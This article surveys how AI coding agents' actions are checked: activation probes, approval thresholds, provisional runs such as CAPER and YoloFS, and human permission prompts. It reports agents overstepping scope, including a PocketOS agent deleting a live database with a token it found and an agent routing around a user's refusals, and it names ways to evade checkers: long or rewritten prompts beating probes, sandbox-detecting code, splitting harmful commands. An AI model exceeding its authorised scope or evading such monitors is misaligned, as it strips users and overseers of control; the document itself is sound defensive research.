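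### Probes as the fast stage

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is helping with an attack. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Only a company that runs the model itself can add one, because services that sell access to closed models don't normally expose activations.

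Companies first used probes to protect chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An early version used a small model as the fast stage and passed about 10% of conversations to a model that cost three times as much to run. The delay formula also works for cost. If the small model costs 1 unit per conversation, the average total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of it. Making the slow stage cheaper would therefore have saved little.

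The team then replaced the small model with a probe and added another probe to the slow stage. This reduced the system's compute use by a further factor of eight, and the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds on the probe's score and sent only the roughly 8% of cases that fell between them to a language model. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, though the difference was within the margin of error, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much.

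Their tests also show that a probe can fail badly on unfamiliar input. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, because it averaged its score over the whole text. A better design, based on the most suspicious stretch of text, missed 3% of these attacks, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, from a probe trained on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions. The probe updates its score at every token, so it can raise an alarm while the agent is still planning a command. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The probe raised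 false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Kimi K3 did so in 0.03%, but it judged each whole session at once.

The probe also added little delay. When it shared a processor with the model and served 64 users at once, the median wait for the agent's first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A separate model call that reasons about the action would add far more.

These probes are meant to detect people misusing a model, which is easier than detecting an agent that exceeds its instructions. A request for a cyberattack is recognisable by its subject, but deleting an old branch looks the same whether or not the user agreed to it. None of these studies shows that a probe can distinguish actions the user agreed to from those the user didn't.

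Detecting prompt injection is closer to what an agent's checker needs to do, but the results are mixed. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tested probes on 280 cases, including 99 in which an agent read an attack and ignored it. Probes trained in the usual way, to separate unsafe cases from all others, mostly detected whether the agent had seen an attack rather than whether it would obey, so they would block agents that had resisted. Training only on agents that had seen an attack fixed part of the problem, but a classifier that read the visible text then did about as well as the probes.

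Text checkers also miss some risks. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that a series of tool calls can be unsafe even though no single message is harmful. Safety models' written verdicts missed this kind of risk, but it could be detected from their activations. For now, a probe makes sense as an extra signal for the fast stage but is a poor choice as the only check on an irreversible action.

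### Setting the two thresholds

The losses from each kind of error give a starting point for setting the fast stage's threshold. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the loss if the harm occurs, and d the loss from waiting for the slow stage. Allowing the action immediately causes an average loss of p × H, so the fast stage should flag it if p is greater than roughly d / H. If the wait is five seconds and the harm would take an hour to repair, the threshold is 5 / 3,600, or about 0.14%.

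If the harm would take 40 hours to repair, the threshold falls to 1 in 29,000. No fast checker can estimate probabilities that precisely, so it is better to send every action in such a tier to the slow stage or to a person.

The slow stage should block an action when the expected loss from allowing it exceeds the expected loss from blocking it. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, H is the loss if a harmful action runs, and B is the loss from blocking a harmless one, the stage should block when p is greater than B / (B + H). If a wrong block loses one minute to a retry and a harmful action loses an hour, the threshold is 60 / 3,660 seconds, or 1.6%. A 50% threshold would be far too permissive in this case.

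These formulas need accurate probabilities, which models often don't provide. Auto mode sets its level of caution in words instead of numbers, but this makes the level harder to adjust in small steps. Where a checker gives a score, the designer should choose the thresholds by testing them on labelled actions.

That choice still depends on how much weight each type of error gets. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights suit a chatbot with many ordinary users and very few attackers. For an agent that can delete a company's database, missed attacks need a much higher weight.

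It is practical to set the fast check's threshold first, choosing the highest one that still catches nearly all the harmful examples. The share of actions it flags then determines the delay. If that share is above 5% and users won't accept the resulting 95th-percentile delay, the designer needs a better fast checker or a quicker second one, because raising the threshold would let more harm through.

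Designers can then set the slow stage's threshold from a limit on false blocks per session. If at most 10% of sessions with 200 checked actions may contain a false block, the false-block rate per action can be no higher than about 0.05%, which is one-eighth of auto mode's rate in March 2026.

Small samples can make a threshold look better than it is. Li and colleagues simulated using about 100 labelled examples to choose a threshold that would make the two-stage system at most two percentage points less accurate than the slow judge. When they chose it using measured accuracy, the actual loss exceeded two points in 40–50% of trials. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced that to about 5%.

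Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many safe examples are needed to support a limit on false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent examples, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. By the same formula, a limit of 0.4% takes about 750. Ten actions from one session don't count as ten independent examples, because they share a task and a user.

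The same arithmetic applies to misses. Even if a checker caught all 52 of Anthropic's overeager actions, that would not establish a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. One of the most useful, though slowest, things an operator can do is therefore to collect more real examples of harm.

A probe that usually scores unsafe attempts above safe ones can still lack a usable threshold. In Gao's tests on prompt injection, one probe gave an unsafe attempt a higher score than a safe one 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Other probes with thresholds meant to allow 10% raised false alarms in 19–20% of the test cases, because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds. Operators should therefore remeasure the rates of missed attempts and false alarms whenever the agent's model, tools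 or typical tasks change.

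## Running an action provisionally while it is judged

The checkers described so far judge an action mainly from its text, and the text of a shell command may not show what the command will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a project again. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard command that follows the instructions in the project's Makefile. The cleaning step might delete only the build folder, which the next build recreates, but in another project the same step might delete the source code and version history. A checker that sees only the command has to allow it in both projects or block it in both.

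*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proposes a system, CAPER, to get around the problem. CAPER runs each shell command but holds back its effects while a model judges what happened, then keeps or discards the result.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued earlier that people can often judge the outcome of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. Their system ran the action first and let the user undo it afterwards. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, it limited what the agent could access. In CAPER, a model judges the outcome instead of the user, before the change becomes permanent.

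### One command from snapshot to verdict

The agent works in a container, a sandbox with its own files and, in this case, no network access. When the agent proposes a command, CAPER takes a snapshot of the container so it can return to that state. It then runs the command and records which files the command reads and changes, which programs it starts and where it tries to connect. CAPER holds back the command's output for now.

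Most of the raw recording is routine, because any program reads many system files when it starts. CAPER reduces it to a report of lasting file changes, connection attempts, output, and reads of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. For output and connection attempts, it lists what the same process had read beforehand, because the process might be leaking that data. It also lists what it omits and shows whether the command finished. The median report in the tests was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the recording.

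In one test, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check the project's dependencies. According to the report, the script read a file of login details and then tried to reach three outside addresses. Nothing in the command or the user's request hinted at this.

A model (GPT-5.6 Luna in the tests) then receives the user's request, the session so far, the command and the report. It decides whether the effects fit the request, because deleting the same files may be the whole task in one session and an accident in another. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. The command doesn't run again, so the agent continues from the same result the model judged. If the model blocks the command, CAPER replaces the container with one made from the snapshot, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

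Holding back a command's output makes even a read reversible. If a command prints a password and is then blocked, the password never reaches the agent.

### Two benchmarks

In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed coding agents in realistic software projects and judged them by what they did to the files, data and permissions. Wu and colleagues used the 682 of *SABER*'s 716 tasks that need only a shell. In 275, a file or a tool's output contains planted instructions. In 174, the request is reasonable but the agent might choose a dangerous method, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the other 233, something in the project, such as a note in a README file, shows that the requested action would be harmful.

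Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, to test the problem in the "make clean" example. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks asks the agent to run a tool that does a normal job, such as deploying a project, but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the tool's code differs. Blocking a twin is always a mistake, so false blocks are easy to count.

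The agent in all the runs below was GLM-5.3-Flash.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

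Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems. Of the six, auto mode, which judges commands from text, had the lowest harm rate on SABER, at 14.8%. YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent its changes afterwards, had the lowest on YoloFS-Ext, at 35.3%. Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER cut the harm rate on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and judging model. The improvement on SABER was much smaller. Auto mode normally uses a Claude model as its classifier, so these figures may not match the product's.

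The same judging model did much worse without the report, blocking 61.8% of the harmless twins and allowing harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When a model instead read the scripts and predicted their effects, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with the real report, but the system still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every compiled program. A cautious model can stop most hidden harm by blocking whatever it can't read, but it needs to see a command's actual effects to recognise that the command is harmless.

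On YoloFS-Ext, the model did even better when it received only the command and the report, without the user's request or the session. Harm fell to 1.0%, with no false blocks. Anthropic likewise found that a longer transcript made its classifier worse. But no user in this benchmark wants the damage, so the request adds little. In real use, people do ask agents to delete things, and the model needs the request to distinguish those deletions from unwanted ones.

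Even with the report, the system needs a capable judge. When a weaker model was the judge, the report reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

CAPER's false-block rate of 1.0% is one twin out of 102, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The rate also counts only blocks of the command that completes the task. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, so at least five of those tasks were harmless twins. On SABER, it blocked nearly a quarter of all commands, and the share of tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. In another 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%, the agent declined or paused to ask before doing any harm. SABER has no harmless twins, so nobody knows how many of CAPER's blocks there were mistakes.

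CAPER also had no advantage over auto mode in SABER's data destruction category, where harm occurred in 14.3% of tasks with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. Deletion is often evident from a command's text, which may be why seeing the effects helped less.

Wu and colleagues revised SABER's scoring rules after finding that the original rules counted some harmless commands as harmful. CAPER's harm rate was lower than auto mode's under the original rules too (9.0% versus 16.0%), so the revision doesn't explain CAPER's lead.

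### Why showing the agent its changes worked less well

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user couldn't fully recover the data. In response, the team built YoloFS, which stores the agent's changes in a staging area so that the agent can work with the new versions while the originals stay unchanged. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the changes and decides whether to commit them, because the agent can't commit them itself.

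In the team's own test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 11 tools with hidden side effects and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it noticed the changes but accepted them. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original. Claude took this to be normal. The originals were still safe because the user hadn't committed any of the changes.

In Wu and colleagues' larger test, the agent used the undo function in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Three of those 66 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks in which it never undid anything. Undoing therefore works well when the agent does it, but in YoloFS the model that chose the command also decides whether to undo it. CAPER gives that decision to a separate model and makes the agent wait for the verdict. It also gives a reason whenever it blocks an action, which helps the agent finish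 the task another way. For example, when a compiled deployment tool overwrote a source file, CAPER discarded the result, and the agent copied the files itself.

The comparison is harsher on YoloFS than normal use would be. Wu and colleagues scored the staged files before any user had reviewed them, although YoloFS relies on that review to catch what the agent accepts. They also allowed every file access, whereas the full version of YoloFS can block a program from reading a secret until the user agrees, because a read can't be undone once the agent has seen the secret.

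### The delay

CAPER's model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, with a 95th percentile of 6.4 seconds. Without the report, the 95th percentile was 11.4 seconds, so the extra evidence made the slow decisions faster. The sandbox adds about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command, mostly for the snapshot, and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

An allowed command therefore takes about 3.7 seconds longer. If a coding agent's steps normally take six seconds, checking every step this way would slow it by about 62%, which many users wouldn't accept. Checking one step in ten would slow it by about 6%. It makes sense to let fixed rules or a fast classifier handle commands whose text shows their effects, and to save provisional runs for builds, project scripts and compiled tools.

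CAPER keeps the result of the provisional run, so the command only has to run once. A system that first ran a ten-minute build in a copy of the environment and then ran it again for real would double the wait.

The file system also affects the delay. In a test that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary Linux file system, except that it took 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. Copying the whole project before each command takes longer as the project grows.

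### Holding back database changes and messages

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. GoEX can keep a transaction open until the user approves the result. This makes the undo reliable, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. GoEX can also make the change at once and have a language model write an operation that reverses it. Nobody has to wait, but the reverse operation may be wrong, so Patil and colleagues first test it on a small mock database. An open transaction suits a check that takes seconds, but one left open overnight until a person can review it could hold up everyone else who needs the data.

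The system can delay sending messages. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It queues the email, tells the agent that the email is queued, and sends it only when the whole group of actions is ready to become final. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email.

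The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, because the surrounding task failed, timed out or was abandoned. Atomix sent none of them and delivered all 500 in a matching set that should have gone out. A comparison system, which tried to undo steps after running them, sent 400 of the unwanted emails. Delayed sending depends on correctly labelling the actions that can't be undone. When the researchers deliberately labelled email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the unwanted emails.

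Queuing a message also works only if the agent can continue without a real answer. An agent can continue after queuing a confirmation email, but not after queuing a question whose answer it needs. If two queued messages belong together and the second fails after the first has been sent, Atomix can only record the problem.

Holding effects back for a whole task lets a checker catch harm that builds up over several steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage, reads logs that contain an access key, and posts a summary of them to the team's chat. Cordon records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can trace the summary back to the key when it judges the message.

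Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows in the researchers' test, while controls modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed those workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the perfect score probably won't carry over to ordinary use. Their rollback test is more generally useful. Cordon discarded staged changes in about four milliseconds and left nothing behind, while Git's standard restore command left a median of 73 differences because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Teams that rely on version control to undo an agent's work may want to check which files it covers.

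### Keeping a safe way out open

A delivery drone can't stop in mid-air while a model assesses a situation. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that keeps a robot moving along a path from which it can still carry out prepared responses, such as landing in a nearby field. A small model on the robot's own computer compares each observation with a store of earlier, safe ones, 20 times a second. If nothing in the store is similar enough, a larger language model assesses whether the situation is dangerous and which response fits.

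Meanwhile, the planner chooses only movements that keep the original route and all the recovery routes possible. This requires an upper limit on how long the larger model will take. If the robot plans 20 steps a second and the model needs at most two seconds, the routes have to stay open for 40 steps. A drone approaching a landing site covered in burning debris could then still turn away after the model responds.

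Robots have since come to depend more directly on language models. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that general models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 began issuing low-level robot commands in 2026, but it still lists delay among the field's open problems.

A software agent can also take steps that leave it free to either complete or abandon the action. For example, it can start a new version of a service beside the old one and move customers over only after the checker approves. If the checker refuses, customers stay on the old version, which is still running.

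### What a provisional run can't hold back or reveal

CAPER can restore only what is inside its container. It would have stopped the PocketOS agent's request from leaving the container and reported the attempt, but it couldn't have shown what the deletion would do, because the deletion happens on Railway's computers. For such actions, the service has to provide a way to hold back or preview the effect. Examples are Railway's 48-hour wait and the dry run, which some cloud services offer to test whether a request would succeed without carrying it out.

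Turning off the network also breaks legitimate commands, such as package downloads. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved sites, since CAPER can discard whatever a download puts in the container. CAPER can't take back data that a command sends out, so the list of sites should be short. They also suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder reply, but a program may behave differently when it gets one.

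Even with the right connections, a single run shows only what the command did that time. A script might delete files only on the first of the month, or only when it finds live credentials. An attacker can also write code that detects the sandbox and does no harm inside it. CAPER keeps the result of the run it judged, so these tricks and conditions don't change what the model has just approved. But the same script could do harm when it runs again, so an earlier approval shouldn't cover the next run.

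An action can also cause harm after its provisional run ends. A command might schedule a job for midnight or add a script that runs at the next release, and the provisional run would show only a small file change. CAPER instructs its model to look for such delayed effects. In the SABER tasks that test for this kind of persistence, the harm rate fell from 20.4% without approval to 7.4% with CAPER. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to CAPER, for example by splitting a harmful change into several commands that each look harmless.

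CAPER checks shell commands and leaves file edits to the agent's other controls. If an edit adds harmful code, CAPER can still catch it when a command runs that code. But it would miss direct edits to files that control a running system, the same gap that Ji and colleagues found in auto mode.

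## When and how to ask a person

Some actions still need a person's approval. A provisional run can't show what a deletion on another company's servers will do, and a model often can't tell whether the user would mind losing a particular file. But asking helps only if the person reads the request and has enough facts to judge it. The evidence on how people handle these requests comes mostly from coding agents and isn't encouraging.

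### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% when it described auto mode in early 2026, and 97% in its August announcement. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer might approve 97% of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Users may also reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that people think harder about a plan, which covers the whole job, than about a single command that interrupts them halfway through.

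Many users admit to skimming permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses the prompts, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

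Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after adjusting for how much each person used agents.

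Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effect on files. In 31 of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request.

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When this reviewer was sent all 125 actions in a test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only 64% of the actions reduced that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows what could happen but doesn't measure how fast real people tire.

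### An experiment with planted commands

For its largest test of human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Only the prompt's text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

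The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Adding these testers as a backup to auto mode would have helped very little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

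The 13.6% probably understates how careful people are in their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a mistake would not have destroyed anything they cared about, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. Anthropic also makes the product that won the comparison. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts lead to careless approval but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

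Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. These appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

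People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, were in charge of a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven.

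The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for actions the user hadn't requested, so participants had good reason to stay alert. These conditions may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Approval also varied with the kind of action. Only 21% of Yan's participants approved a public post about the user's trip, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many people would find helpful.

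Yan also tested a version in which a model handled routine actions and passed doubtful ones to the participant. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants then approved 46% of them. Sending a flagged action to a person can therefore let through an action that the model had correctly caught. If a rule already forbids the action, the system should block it and let the agent find another way.

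### Rules that nobody told the checker

Automatic checkers can take over most approvals, but they often err because users rarely say exactly what the agent may change. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, measured this problem in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. An answer key defined which objects each task allowed the agent to change. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions outside that scope, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of the acceptable actions.

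In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. The agent tried to delete someone else's files too, and the checker approved the action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules like this one, which were in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. So the miss rates reflect the vagueness of the requests as much as the quality of the checkers.

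The researchers then added a scope statement to each request. It named the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. For example, the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user Alex and to the login component. They submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, with scope statement | False blocks, original request | False blocks, with scope statement |
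|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting miss rate is higher here than in the original run because its checker decided some of the 24 actions differently the second time. The drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance, but the other improvements are too large for that. The two error rates rarely fall together. A scope statement can lower both because it gives the checker information instead of changing how cautious it is.

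Stronger models weren't a reliable substitute for asking a person. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it was prompted to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false blocks on a separate set of 224 acceptable actions rose from 23 to 134.

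Giving the checkers more facts about the targets didn't help on its own either. Across ten model settings, the miss rate was 58% without tool outputs and 62% with them. But once the checkers had a scope statement, adding tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so the checker needs both the rule about ownership and the earlier search result that names the owner.

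In one run with scope statements, Codex's checker also approved 16 of the 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as having low authorisation and medium risk. Its explanations often mentioned that the change was small or reversible. If a scope statement is meant to be binding, the checker's policy has to state that low risk doesn't excuse breaking it.

The agents also behaved better. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with scope statements, none attempted an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

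These results are close to a best case. The researchers used the answer key to write complete, correct statements, and the benchmark deliberately uses vague requests. A real user may forget a restriction or get one wrong, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete statements.

### Asking once or asking every time

The system can ask a person about each action as it comes up, or ask once at the start what the agent may change and apply the answer automatically. Commercial products mostly do neither well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that they often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that was hard to understand or control.

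Suppose a user, Alex, tells an agent to "cancel my failed jobs". The agent searches the cluster and finds nine failed jobs that belong to Alex and five that belong to a colleague on the same project. Asking about each action could take up to 14 prompts. Alex could instead answer a single question that sets the scope: cancel Alex's nine jobs and leave the other five alone. Once Alex agrees, ordinary code can check each cancellation against the approved list, without a model or another prompt.

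Yan's study is the best evidence against relying on rules set in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for participants who reviewed each action. Their total time, including writing the rules, wasn't reliably shorter.

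The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decisions. Participants chose "ask", which looks like a cautious compromise, for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

"Ask" was also a reasonable answer to a very broad question. Few people can say in advance whether an assistant should ever spend money, because that depends on the purchase, but Alex can easily say which jobs to cancel today. A question about scope should therefore cover one task and name specific objects, and the answer should settle what happens to everything else.

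For most work, asking once about scope is better. It uses the person's attention where the evidence suggests people are most likely to disagree, and it gives the checker a rule it would otherwise lack. But a mistake in the scope affects every later action, so an irreversible action with a large possible loss should still get its own approval, even if it is in scope.

### Choosing when to interrupt

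Agents can't be relied on to notice that they need to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 requests of varying vagueness, with approval prompts turned off. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 68% were fully correct when the request named the exact target, compared with 9% when the target was described most vaguely. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a shared or live system as when it couldn't.

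The software around the model affected how often it asked the user a question. The same small OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs inside Codex but in only 11% inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The researchers suspect that Codex gives the model a clearer way to ask. These tests used small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may ask more often. Even so, if a request to change or delete something matches several objects, the software should make the agent ask which one the user means.

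In a survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site about its customers, gives examples. An engineer at Gusto approves each action by hand when a session can change production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

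On a long task, a question partway through can also prevent wasted work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats this as a scheduling problem in which the system decides after each step whether to continue or ask the user to check, to minimise the total time the user needs. In a simplified example, a task has 20 one-minute steps, each with a 3% chance of a mistake that spoils the steps after it. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo an average of 5.2 minutes of work. Adding a check after step ten reduces this to 3.0 minutes, which saves time overall if the extra check takes the user less than about two minutes. This calculation applies only to work that the agent can redo, so the user needs to check an irreversible step before it runs.

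### What a request should show

The person needs to know what the action will do. AWS recommends giving reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences, with the key points first and the full record available on the same screen. Salerno and colleagues recommend stating whether the action can be undone and how. A useful request for the PocketOS deletion might have looked like this:

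| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete a storage volume at Railway |
| What it affects | The live customer database and its backups |
| What the user asked for | Work in the staging environment only |
| Can it be undone? | No undo period for requests from programs |
| Access used | A token the agent found on the user's machine |
| Alternative | Stop and ask the user for a working login |

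Software should look up the facts in such a request wherever it can. The PocketOS agent was wrong about what the volume held, so a description in its own words would have repeated the mistake. The agent's reasons can still be useful, but they should appear below the facts and be labeled as the agent's. For shell commands, the report from a provisional run can supply the list of changed files. In the developer survey, people who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without close review. The survey can't show that the habit caused the extra care, but a list of changes gives a reviewer something definite to check.

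The request should also let the person choose between refusing one action and refusing anything with the same aim. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several of Codex's requests, after which it stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A plain "deny" button doesn't distinguish "don't read my password file" from "don't do anything that needs my password". If the person chooses the broader refusal, the system should add it to the task's scope statement so that the checker can enforce it.

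The system shouldn't treat a series of approvals as a standing preference, since the user may have been rushed or tired. If it detects a pattern, it can propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one colleague, and ask the user to confirm it.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

The company with a million agent actions a day has about 300 questions left for people. Suppose they arrive over an eight-hour day and take four minutes each. That is 1,200 minutes of work, or enough to occupy 2.5 people full time. Two reviewers could answer only 240 questions, leaving 60 unanswered at the end of the day. Three could answer them all, but some questions would have to wait because they arrive at irregular times.

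Erlang C, a formula originally developed for telephone exchanges, estimates how long. Let s be the average time per question, c the number of reviewers, and a the workload, meaning the number of questions per minute multiplied by s. Here a is 300 / 480 × 4 = 2.5. The probability P that a question has to wait is

P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a).

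The average wait is P × s / (c − a). With three reviewers, X is 15.6 and the other terms add up to 6.6, so P is 15.6 / 22.2, or 70%. The average wait is then 0.70 × 4 / 0.5, or 5.6 minutes. A fourth reviewer reduces it to 51 seconds:

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Questions that wait | Average wait | 95th percentile of wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 5.6 minutes | 21 minutes |
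| 4 | 63% | 32% | 51 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 13 seconds | 1.5 minutes |

These times don't include the four minutes a reviewer spends on each question. A manager who saw only that three reviewers were busy 83% of the time might think the team was the right size, even though one question in 20 would wait more than 21 minutes.

Shortening each review helps even more than hiring more reviewers. If clearer requests cut the average review from four minutes to two, three reviewers would keep the average wait to about 11 seconds. This works only if reviewers spend less time finding the facts, not less time thinking about them.

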